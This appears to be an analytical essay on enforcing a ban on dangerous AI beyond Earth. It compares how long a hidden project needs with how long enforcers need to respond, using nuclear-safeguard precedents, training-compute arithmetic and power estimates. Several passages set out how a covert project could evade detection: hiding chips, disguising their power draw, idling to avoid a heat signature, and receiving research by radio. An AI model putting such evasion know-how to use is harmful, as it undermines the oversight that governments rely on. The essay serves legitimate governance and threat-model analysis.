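# Hidden AI projects and enforcement travel times across the solar system

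## The two times being compared

Governments may one day forbid the development of the most dangerous AI systems, much as most of them have renounced nuclear weapons. To enforce such a ban, someone has to notice a project that breaks it and stop the project before it succeeds. Distance hardly affects that task on Earth, because an inspector or a soldier can reach almost any building within a day or two. But a radio signal from Neptune takes four hours to reach Earth, and a spacecraft sent to investigate may need years to get there.

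A mining company working on an asteroid in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, could land several thousand AI chips along with its drills and ore processors. It could install the chips in a disused tunnel and report their electricity use as part of its refining. Some months later, a telescope near Earth might detect more waste heat than the declared refinery should give off. Could anyone then stop the computing before it produces the kind of AI system the ban is meant to prevent?

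### Project time and response time

A *hidden project* is an effort, concealed from the enforcing authority, to build or run prohibited AI. *Dangerous capability* is the level of AI ability that the restriction exists to prevent. People set that level differently, and an estimate of how long a project needs is hard to interpret unless the level is specified. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to prevent AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they would halt progress earlier, before AI can automate AI research. Their draft treaty would ban training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

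*Interdiction* means stopping a project by remote command, boarding, seizure or destruction. Whether it comes in time depends on two durations, both measured from the moment the first usable evidence leaves the site. In the mining case, that is when the excess heat leaves the asteroid, some minutes before it reaches the telescope. *Project time* ends when the project reaches dangerous capability, and *response time* ends when someone disables the project. Response time includes the signal's journey because the chips keep working while the signal travels.

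Response time has four parts. *Light lag* is the one-way travel time of a signal at the speed of light. The *fixed delay* covers assessment, decision and preparation, which take the same time whatever the distance. *Transit time* is what a spacecraft needs from departure to arrival. Then the enforcers still have to disable the site. Interdiction succeeds if

light lag + fixed delay + transit time + time to disable < project time.

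If enforcers can shut the site down by radio, a second light lag takes the place of the transit time.

Now let D be the whole duration of the project, from its first day to dangerous capability, and let s be the time that passes before usable evidence leaves the site. Project time is D − s, so the test can also read

s + light lag + fixed delay + transit time + time to disable < D.

Each term on the left counts equally, so a sensor that exposes the project a month sooner helps as much as a ship that arrives a month sooner. In a hypothetical case, the project needs 24 months and evidence leaves after 6, which makes project time 18 months. The fixed delay is 2 months, the flight takes 14, disabling the site takes 1, and light lag is about half an hour. Response time is therefore 17 months, and the enforcers succeed with a month to spare. If the evidence leaves after 8 months instead, the same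 response finishes a month too late. If the operators hide the site so well that s exceeds D, no ship can arrive in time.

In practice the enforcers will not know D and may have only a rough idea of s, so the test will usually give them a probability of arriving in time. The test also implies a *critical distance*, at which response time equals project time. Beyond that distance, enforcers arrive too late. If a project is short enough, the fixed delay alone uses up the available time, so enforcers are late even on the Moon.

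### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have made a similar comparison for decades. A country's *breakout time* is how long it would need, after deciding to do so, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. A longer breakout time gives other governments more time to find out and react.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, has more exact terms for the parts of this idea. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. "Conversion time" is the time it takes to turn material into the finished metal parts of a bomb, and it depends on the material's starting form. "Timeliness detection goals" are the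 agency's targets for how soon it should notice that a significant quantity has gone missing, and inspectors use them to decide how often to visit.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
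| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Longer goals may apply in a country where the agency has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activity exists. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps the same quantities and conversion times. It describes detection time as an estimate of the time available to notice a step toward a bomb, which is close to project time as defined above.

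In estimating conversion times, the agency cautiously assumes that the state has already built its conversion plant, tested the process with dummy parts and assembled the bomb's non-nuclear parts. An equally cautious estimate for the asteroid would assume that the chips, power supply and software all work before any evidence leaves the asteroid.

The detection goal for metal is one month, about three times the conversion time, so a state that took the metal just after an inspection could finish the bomb parts before the next one. The goals also cover only detection, not how other governments respond to a violation or how long they take. That omission matters less on Earth, where aircraft can reach a suspect plant in hours, than it would for a site many months' flight away.

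Writers on AI agreements have started to reason in the same way. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a state withdrawing from a treaty should have to give at least enough notice for the remaining members to stay ahead of that state. It uses construction time as a yardstick, which is around 4 months for the fastest frontier data center so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one of gigawatt scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the agency's checks of facility design, which could help inspectors check that a data center has no hidden room of undeclared chips.

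### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A careful inventory can reveal that plutonium is missing from a store, but it can't reveal that someone has copied an AI model, because the original stays where it was. The copy can reach an asteroid on a storage drive in a miner's luggage.

For this reason the AI counterpart of "starting material" is mostly knowledge, and how much of it a project has greatly affects project time. In the *existing-model case* the project already holds a dangerous model and only has to run it, much like a state that already has plutonium metal. In the *training-run case* the operators know the method and need one large training run. In the *research case* they must still discover how to build the system. A single leak can move a project from the research case to the existing-model case overnight, whereas a state with natural uranium has to enrich it.

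The amount of plutonium in a bomb also stays about the same over the decades, and the agency's figure was 8 kg in both 2001 and 2022. AI has no such constant because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data quickly raise the capability that a given amount of training computation produces. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore permit stronger models later than at the start. Partly for that reason, their draft restricts research as well as computing. They also concede that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, so the AI equivalent of a significant quantity is a guess from the outset.

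Chips resemble plutonium more than software does. They are specialized and expensive, and frontier development takes thousands of them, so the same draft bases its verification on finding chips, tracking them and monitoring their use.

### Distances in the solar system

Astronomers measure distances between planets in *astronomical units*. One astronomical unit (AU) is the average distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km, which light travels in 8.3 minutes. In The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, space settlement advocate Al Globus writes that the distance between Earth and Mars ranges from 54.6 to 401 million km. The other planetary figures below treat the orbits as circles, which is accurate enough here.

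| Place | Mean distance from Sun (AU) | Distance from Earth (AU) | One-way light lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 1.5 | 0.4–2.7 | 3–22 minutes |
| Main asteroid belt | 2.1–3.3 | 1.1–4.3 | 9–36 minutes |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 4.2–6.2 | 35–52 minutes |
| Saturn | 9.6 | 8.6–10.6 | 1.2–1.5 hours |
| Uranus | 19.2 | 18.2–20.2 | 2.5–2.8 hours |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 29.1–31.1 | 4.0–4.3 hours |

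Globus notes that France and Germany always share a border, while places in space keep moving relative to one another. The distance between Earth and an asteroid 2.8 AU from the Sun grows from about 1.8 AU to 3.8 AU and shrinks back in roughly fifteen months. These straight-line distances determine how long a signal takes, but they are a poor guide to travel time because a spacecraft follows a curved path around the Sun and often has to wait for the planets to line up.

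### Where the question comes from

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that humanity should stay out of space for at least the next few centuries. According to Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* (2022), Deudney holds that Earth could not prevent space colonies from developing unfriendly AI, because they would lie outside its direct sphere of influence. Fenwick adds that the book spends little time on AI and focuses mainly on nuclear weapons and the deliberate steering of asteroids.

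Critics of the book have given two replies. According to Centauri Dreams' *Dark Skies* (2020), a review of the book, AI is so useful that someone will develop it whether or not people settle space. That may be true, but it concerns whether settlement would cause dangerous AI, not whether a ban would hold once settlements exist. Globus argues that distance could instead make AI less dangerous, because thousands or millions of kilometers of vacuum would separate settlements from Earth and from each other, and even a superintelligence might find that hard to cross. Dangerous research in fields such as genetic engineering and nanotechnology could also be done in remote facilities, which others could destroy if the research got out of hand.

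This reply is weaker for AI than for microbes or nanomachines, since software can leave by radio. It also assumes that someone could reach the facility soon enough to destroy it. Globus complains that Deudney never quantifies anything, but he gives no figure for that journey either.

Other writers have approached the problem through law. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that jurisdiction weakens with distance, because the situation can change before instructions arrive. Wiener and Hamilton, in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (2025), call for new institutions to manage risks that involve several celestial bodies, though the two risks they analyze in detail are contamination and asteroid impacts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether states should agree not to put data centers on submarines or in bunkers, and Forethought's *Will We Really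 Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) warns that developers could exploit unclear jurisdiction over computing in orbit. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) argues that between stars and galaxies, punishment from afar would always come too late, so enforcement has to be local.

No published work appears to compare project time with response time when the response includes travel across the solar system. The closest is *Agreements Have a Clock*, in which the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries on Earth, with proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A in mind. In the model, one country secretly resumes development while the other keeps its promise. The honest country stays ahead if it detects the breach and acts in less time than the cheater needs to catch up. This is the second form of the test above, measured from the start of the breach and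 without travel time.

Gan finds that the available time shrinks as a pause goes on, because the stock of chips keeps growing. With computing power doubling every six months, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system designed to catch cheating within a year would be fast enough in the first month of such a pause, but a year later it could report a breach after ten months, when the cheater had already caught up. A sealed site on an asteroid would avoid part of this effect because its stock of chips would grow only when a ship delivered more, though it could still receive better software by radio.

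In Gan's model, the honest country responds to a breach by restarting its own AI program at home, whereas interdiction in the asteroid case means reaching the other side's machines. Gan also asks how much monitoring it takes to make cheating unattractive, which is less than it takes to stop it. With the paper's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from cheating and being caught in time. A 32 percent chance of timely detection is then enough to make cheating no better than compliance. At that detection rate, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so an authority that cannot tolerate even one success needs to detect hidden projects far more reliably than deterrence requires.

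## How long a hidden project needs once it has chips

The mining company in the asteroid example has several thousand AI chips in a disused tunnel. Those chips may take anywhere from a few hours to more than a decade to yield something dangerous, depending mainly on what else the operators have brought. The operators may have a finished model (the existing-model case), a complete method for making one (the training-run case), or neither (the research case). The estimates below all start from working chips, because getting chips to a remote site and keeping them powered and repaired is a separate problem.

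Each estimate also depends on what level of capability counts as dangerous. For running or training a model, the frontier models of 2026 are a reasonable threshold. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and the models of 2026 already do a good part of that research at the companies that build them. This threshold may be too low for a ban aimed only at superintelligence. The research case uses a higher threshold, AI that matches or surpasses top human experts at nearly everything.

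### Running a finished model

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, that must be loaded into the memory of chips to run. Companies keep the size of their best models secret. In a reply on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each word fragment they produce. If that is one eighth of a model's total, the whole model has 3.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit in the memory of about 45 H100 chips.

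A thousand chips could run more than 4,000 copies of such a model, each writing 50 fragments a second, if the chips reached a fifth of their peak speed. Each fragment takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or 9 × 10^11 FLOP, so the chips would produce about 220,000 fragments a second in total.

Installing the software and loading the file might take hours or days. In the asteroid example, the telescope detects waste heat, which the chips give off only once they are working. By then the model is running and project time is zero, so no response can be fast enough. Enforcers would need earlier evidence, such as a report that someone had copied the model on Earth, or a cargo record that didn't match the declared drills and ore processors.

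If the stolen model falls short of the level that the ban is meant to prevent, the operators still have to improve it, as in the research case, but with several thousand capable assistants.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The length of a training run follows from a simple division:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization).

*Utilization* is the share of their theoretical speed that the chips achieve. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40 percent utilization 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10^19. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Other combinations follow in the same way:

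| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |

At 30 percent utilization every entry would be a third longer.

The 10^26 FLOP column matters most because it is close to what leading models now take to train. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions.

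Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods found since then have cut the compute needed to a third, a developer could now match it with about 10^26. Nesov expects the next, larger generation to need around 1.5 × 10^27, which would take 10,000 chips twelve years. So 10^26 is a fair estimate of what a hidden project needs to match the frontier of 2026, but much too low for getting well ahead of it.

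The 10^15 figure assumes that the chips use 16-bit numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. If the operators can train in 8 bits without spoiling the model, the times in the table fall by up to half.

### Data, rehearsals and failed runs

The formula covers a single run that works the first time. Operators who have only read about a method will rarely manage that. They have to check that their software works on their own chips, choose settings, and start again when something fails. If this extra work takes e times as much computing as the final run, the total time grows by a factor of 1 + e. With e = 2, the 10,000-chip project needs 2.4 years instead of 290 days.

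Small tests can replace some of the large ones. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to compress text, helps developers forecast the model's strength after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure anything about reinforcement learning. Some methods also work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a model at a time. It might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in one of 10^25, so a team that tried it only in small runs would see little reason to use it.

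The operators also need good data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

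This means a leaked description of a model's design would help a hidden project less than a leaked dataset. The training-run case therefore assumes either a large theft or a well-prepared team that left Earth with its data, code and reinforcement learning exercises. A project without these falls partly under the research case, even if its operators know the method well.

### How algorithmic progress shortens the run

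*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a run that would take 1,000 chips 7.9 years with present methods would take 1.3 years with methods available a year from now, and about 80 days with those available in two.

Patel and Han's results suggest a slower pace. If their two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year. But their models were tiny, and they tested only published methods and only the first stage of training, so they probably missed much of what large companies have gained.

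A project with few chips would do best to wait before it starts its run. If it waits w years, and the run would take T years with present methods, then

total time = w + T ÷ g^w,

where g is the yearly gain. Another week of waiting pays off as long as it shortens the run by more than a week. With a sixfold gain, that holds until the run is down to 6.7 months. The table shows how soon a 10^26 run could finish if the operators time it as well as possible.

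| Chips | No further progress | 1.9-fold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 29 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 100 | 79 years | 7.7 years | 3.3 years |

When algorithms improve rapidly, the number of chips matters much less than the training formula implies. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a project with a tenth as many chips finishes only about 1.3 years later. Limiting how many chips can leave Earth would then give enforcers little extra time unless something also slowed algorithmic progress.

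Waiting also makes a project harder to catch. Idle chips give off almost no heat, so a 1,000-chip project could sit unnoticed for a year and a half and then run for 6.7 months. If the heat is the first evidence, enforcers have only those 6.7 months to stop the project, even though it takes two years in total. The same would be true of a 100-chip project, except that it would wait longer before running.

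### Whether a hidden project would share the gain

The sixfold figure covers years in which companies kept hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Under a global restriction like the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, most of the people who now produce the gains would have to stop that work.

Some progress would probably continue in secret. One member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, has imagined a full shutdown in which a covert project with 100,000 chips improves its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude over a decade, a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 per year. At those rates, a 1,000-chip project would need five to seven years to complete the equivalent of a 10^26 run, even with the best timing.

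Plan A itself would have nearly the opposite effect. It requires developers to publish their AI research, so that rival governments can see what everyone is doing. A hidden project would then only have to receive the papers, which would reach an asteroid by radio in under an hour. Plan A accepts that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. In its scenario, legal developers therefore improve AI mostly by adding chips, while regulators hold back algorithmic progress.

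According to the paper, new architectures and optimization methods are likely to spread easily. The spread of huge libraries of reinforcement learning exercises, software written for particular hardware, and methods that pay off only at large scale is less of a concern. The 80-day figure above also looks too short, because some methods help less in smaller runs. Two years of sixfold annual gains shrink the 10^26 FLOP run to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and at that size some of the methods behind the gains would be less effective.

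A restriction also can't undo progress made before it starts. If sixfold gains continue for three more years and a ban then stops all research, matching the 2026 frontier will take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or two weeks on 1,000 chips.

### Limits on the size of training runs

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets fixed limits, with monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and a ban from 10^24 FLOP. By the same formula, a run on 1,000 chips reaches the first limit after 7 hours and the second after 29 days. Matching a frontier model now takes 10^26 FLOP, or 7.9 years on the same chips, so the ban leaves a hundredfold safety margin.

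How long the margin lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. If their efficiency grows sixfold a year, the margin is gone after 2.6 years, when a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could do what takes 10^26 today. At 1.9-fold a year, it lasts about seven years. At the slow pace imagined for a full shutdown, it would last between ten and twenty. The margin therefore depends largely on the draft's restrictions on research, and research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

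Existing proposals for ordinary regulation set much higher thresholds. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic treated 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported a California AI safety law, and since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10^26 alone would miss some capable models, and that the models' abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research should count too. A threshold of 10^25 is sensible for deciding which companies must publish safety plans, but as a ban it would leave only a tenfold margin, which sixfold yearly progress would use up in under 16 months.

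### When AI does part of the research

The research case is the hardest to estimate because AI has begun to change the speed of research. Between August and October 2026, the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

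The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

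Bottlenecks matter a great deal to a hidden project, and the likeliest one is computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the connection with a simple model. Researchers have ideas for better algorithms, and they need chips to test them. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × computing for experiments).

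Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, uses this to infer how much AI is helping. For overall progress to go twice as fast, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress and the growth in training compute hasn't sped up. With a fixed amount of computing for experiments, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Since easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up, Cotra puts the current increase in labor at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

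The same square root slows a project with few chips. With a hundredth of the computing and the same labor, it would make discoveries at a tenth of the pace. If AI does all the research, the same stock of chips must supply the labor and run the experiments, so a hundredth of the chips means a hundredth of both, and a hundredth of the pace.

A small project could still speed up over time. Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, discusses the *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. A sealed site on an asteroid would have just such a fixed stock. Whether the explosion happens depends on a quantity called r, commonly estimated as

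r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If r is above 1, each improvement in the algorithms adds enough research capacity to bring the next one sooner. Progress slows if r is below 1, because the AI researchers don't improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In Davidson's illustrative chart, progress with r above 1 rises sharply five to eight months after AI takes over all software research.

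Past data may exaggerate r, because companies kept enlarging their training runs, which made scale-dependent methods look better. Davidson shows how to correct for this with another set of invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it. The apparent gain is 3.3-fold. Now suppose the company also tries its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain is only 2.5-fold. Davidson concludes that the correction is probably small and asks companies to publish the data needed to measure it.

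If r is above 1, research could finish within months of full automation, even if no more ships reached the site. But the chart starts only when AI can do all the software research, and r doesn't indicate how long a small project would take to get there.

### The covert project in AI 2040

The most detailed public attempt to estimate how long a hidden project needs once it has chips is *AI 2040*, the scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026 to set out Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, trace nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centers that both sides inspect. *AI 2040* then examines what China could achieve by cheating if it began diverting chips a year before the deal.

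They estimate with 80 percent confidence that a competent effort could secretly acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find the site later. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent. He reports that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

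With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes less than two days, so the decade must be almost entirely research. The project aims to go far beyond the models of 2026, first to AI that matches top human experts in every field and then to superintelligence. The paper estimates a chance of around 10 percent that the project reaches expert level undetected before 2040, and a chance of about 50 percent that the agreement itself collapses or badly erodes by then.

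One reader found the decade hard to believe. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and in the scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader took the branch about a Chinese covert project to imply expert-level AI around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044, and asked why the project would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies would have done in one, especially when the plan makes nearly all new algorithms public.

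According to the paper, the main constraint on a covert project would be computing power, since it would have about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the capable AI systems that remain legal, because their providers would monitor them for signs of AI research. Regulators would also hold back the public algorithms it could copy.

Cotra's formula offers a rough check on this answer. With a thirtieth of the leaders' computing power and as much labor, the project would work at 18 percent of their pace and need about five and a half years to match one year of their progress. If its researchers were all AI systems running on the same chips, it would need thirty years. A decade falls between these two estimates, so the claim is more plausible than it looks. The calculation leaves out whatever the project could learn from published work,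 which would shorten the time.

The date of the agreement matters too. In the scenario, it starts about a year before AI can take over programming at the leading companies. Larsen (2026), who helped write the scenario, considers covert projects much more worrying in *Plan A* if an agreement comes after that point. Operators could then take a finished AI programmer into hiding and start with much of the labor they would otherwise lack. Larsen also writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain, and that further work could improve the estimate a good deal.

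Anthropic's disclosure about training compute, made five months after the scenario, makes the decade look less secure. In the forum thread, backslashN argues that if training a frontier model takes only 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored chips could become dangerous very soon, perhaps already. Another commenter infers that a pause could not last as long as the scenario assumes, since training takes less computing than people thought and better algorithms are easier to find. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require, which nobody outside the companies knows. The disclosure clearly shortens the time a hidden project would need for a training run, but it bears less directly on the time needed for research, where experiments use much of the computing.

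A remote site would probably be far smaller than the project in the scenario. If the scenario's 1.5 million H100-equivalents are a thirtieth of what the leading companies had, those companies had about 45 million. A tunnel with 5,000 chips would have about one nine-thousandth as many. By Cotra's formula, even with labor equal to the leaders', it would need about 95 years to make one year of their progress. No one has tested the formula over such a range. Still, it suggests that a few thousand chips could run a stolen model, and could train a strong one given the right methods and data, but are far too few to discover a much better one by trial and error.

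The exception would be a new kind of algorithm that needs much less computing. One critic of the scenario points to the human brain, which by a common but very uncertain estimate does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, about as many as a single H100. By that measure, the covert project in the scenario would have enough computing for 1.5 million brains and the tunnel enough for 5,000, but nobody knows how to write the program. The authors reply that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that sudden improvements that work with far less computing than the frontier uses have been rare. They accept that advances in neuroscience might change this.

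## Getting, powering and keeping chips far from Earth

To train or run AI far from Earth, a hidden project's operators have to fly chips to the site, power and cool them, and replace the ones that fail. Distance therefore slows the project as well as its pursuers. No one has yet done any of this far from Earth, so the best evidence comes from companies preparing to put AI chips in low Earth orbit.

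### Computing in Earth orbit

On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers, a system SpaceX calls Starmind. As Riley reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (2026), the satellites would orbit between 500 and 1,002 km above Earth, and SpaceX must have the first one operating by November 25, 2033. The license then requires 100,000 satellites by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, and it lapses if SpaceX misses any of these dates. Elon Musk, who runs the company, says the first could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027.

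Nvidia has worked with SpaceX to design a computer for these satellites. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), it links 72 of Nvidia's newest GPUs and weighs about half a tonne, a third as much as the ground version. If each GPU does the work of four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, one of these computers equals about 290 H100s. A project that wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 35 of them, weighing 17 tonnes. The half-tonne figure may not include the radiators and solar panels, and Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much power the computer draws.

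Distance from Earth hardly protects satellites in low orbit. They matter for deep space mainly because they create a market for AI computers that can survive there, which a hidden project would otherwise have to develop itself. Nvidia and SpaceX expect to publish a reference design that other space companies can build on, and *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that other AI spacecraft may use the same platform.

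SpaceX has also asked to retire some of its higher satellites into orbits around Earth or the Sun, instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC deferred the request because it lacked information. If the FCC approves it, computers with 72 GPUs each could end up orbiting the Sun, and most of their chips might still work. The FCC could require SpaceX to destroy the chips first.

For now, orbit holds only small demonstrations of AI computing. Forethought's May 2026 study of orbital data centers mentions a 60 kg satellite carrying one H100, which the startup Starcloud launched in 2025, and twelve Chinese satellites that have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model.

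No one appears to have built or funded a substantial AI computing site beyond Earth orbit, so the figures below for asteroids and outer planets are extrapolations. Starcloud plans to send a prototype data center to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, 2026). Nvidia chips will also go on lunar exploration missions, but these are Jetson units, small processors for use on board a spacecraft (Lee, *SpaceX, NVIDIA push space AI from lunar exploration toward orbital data centers*, 2026).

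### Power from sunlight

An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the processors, networking and cooling around it roughly double that. At 1.4 kW per chip, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw 14 MW. Forethought expects computing per watt to improve five- to tenfold every few years, so a project that bought its chips a few years from now might get the same computing from 1.4 to 2.8 MW. All the areas and masses below would then shrink in proportion.

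Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. Near Earth it delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so at a distance of d astronomical units

panel area = power × d² ÷ (efficiency × 1,361 W/m²).

The table applies this to 14 MW, assuming panels that turn 30 percent of sunlight into electricity. The last column starts from Forethought's estimate of about 91 watts per kilogram near Earth for the solar arrays on SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and reduces it with distance by the same square law.

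| Place | Sunlight (W/m²) | Panel area (km²) | Panel mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Earth | 1,361 | 0.03 | 150 |
| Mars orbit | 586 | 0.08 | 360 |
| Ceres, in the main belt | 177 | 0.26 | 1,200 |
| Jupiter | 50 | 0.9 | 4,200 |
| Saturn | 15 | 3.2 | 14,000 |
| Neptune | 1.5 | 31 | 140,000 |

Forethought puts the cost of radiation-hardened solar cells with 30 percent efficiency at $50 to $100 per watt, and that of the ordinary silicon cells that Starlink uses at 20 to 50 cents. A 14 MW plant at Ceres needs cells that would produce 107 MW near Earth. The radiation-hardened cells would cost $5 billion to $11 billion, and the silicon ones less than $60 million. Most operators would probably choose silicon, even though it is only about 20 percent efficient and so needs about 50 percent more area.

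The table also assumes that the panels always face the Sun. On the surface of a spinning asteroid, they are in darkness about half the time, so the site needs at least twice the panel area, plus batteries. Ceres turns once every nine hours, so its nights are short. A night on the Moon lasts two weeks, except on a few ridges near the poles that get almost constant sunlight.

### Why nuclear power takes over

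A reactor produces the same power at any distance from the Sun. NASA once set a target for a lunar reactor of 40 kW from no more than six tonnes, or 6.7 watts per kilogram. At that ratio 14 MW of reactors would weigh 2,100 tonnes, whether at Mars or at Neptune. Panels and reactors weigh the same where

91 ÷ d² = 6.7,

which gives a distance of 3.7 AU, between the main belt and Jupiter. Panels half as heavy would push the crossover out to about Jupiter's orbit. For panels on a spinning surface, which work half the time, it moves in to 2.6 AU, even before counting the batteries. Large reactors usually produce more power per kilogram than small ones, which would bring it closer still. By Saturn, panels would weigh almost seven times as much as reactors.

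Reactors that have flown in space produced only a few kilowatts, so a 14 MW plant would be a large increase. It would also need uranium, which governments track. If the reactor turned a quarter of its heat into electricity, it would give off 42 MW of waste heat on top of the 14 MW from the chips, making the site easier to find with a telescope.

These demands are heavy for training but light for running a stolen model. The 45 H100s that could hold a frontier model in memory would draw 63 kW. Supplying that power at Ceres would take about 1,200 square meters of solar panels weighing five tonnes.

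A hidden project could also use another facility's power supply instead of bringing its own. If the mining company in the asteroid example can divert 7 MW from its refinery's supply, Nvidia space computers equivalent to 5,000 H100s would add only about nine tonnes to the cargo, not counting cooling. The solar panels or reactor on the cargo list would have a legitimate use, so inspectors would have to look for the chips themselves.

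### Getting rid of the heat

In a vacuum, chips can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides sheds, per square meter,
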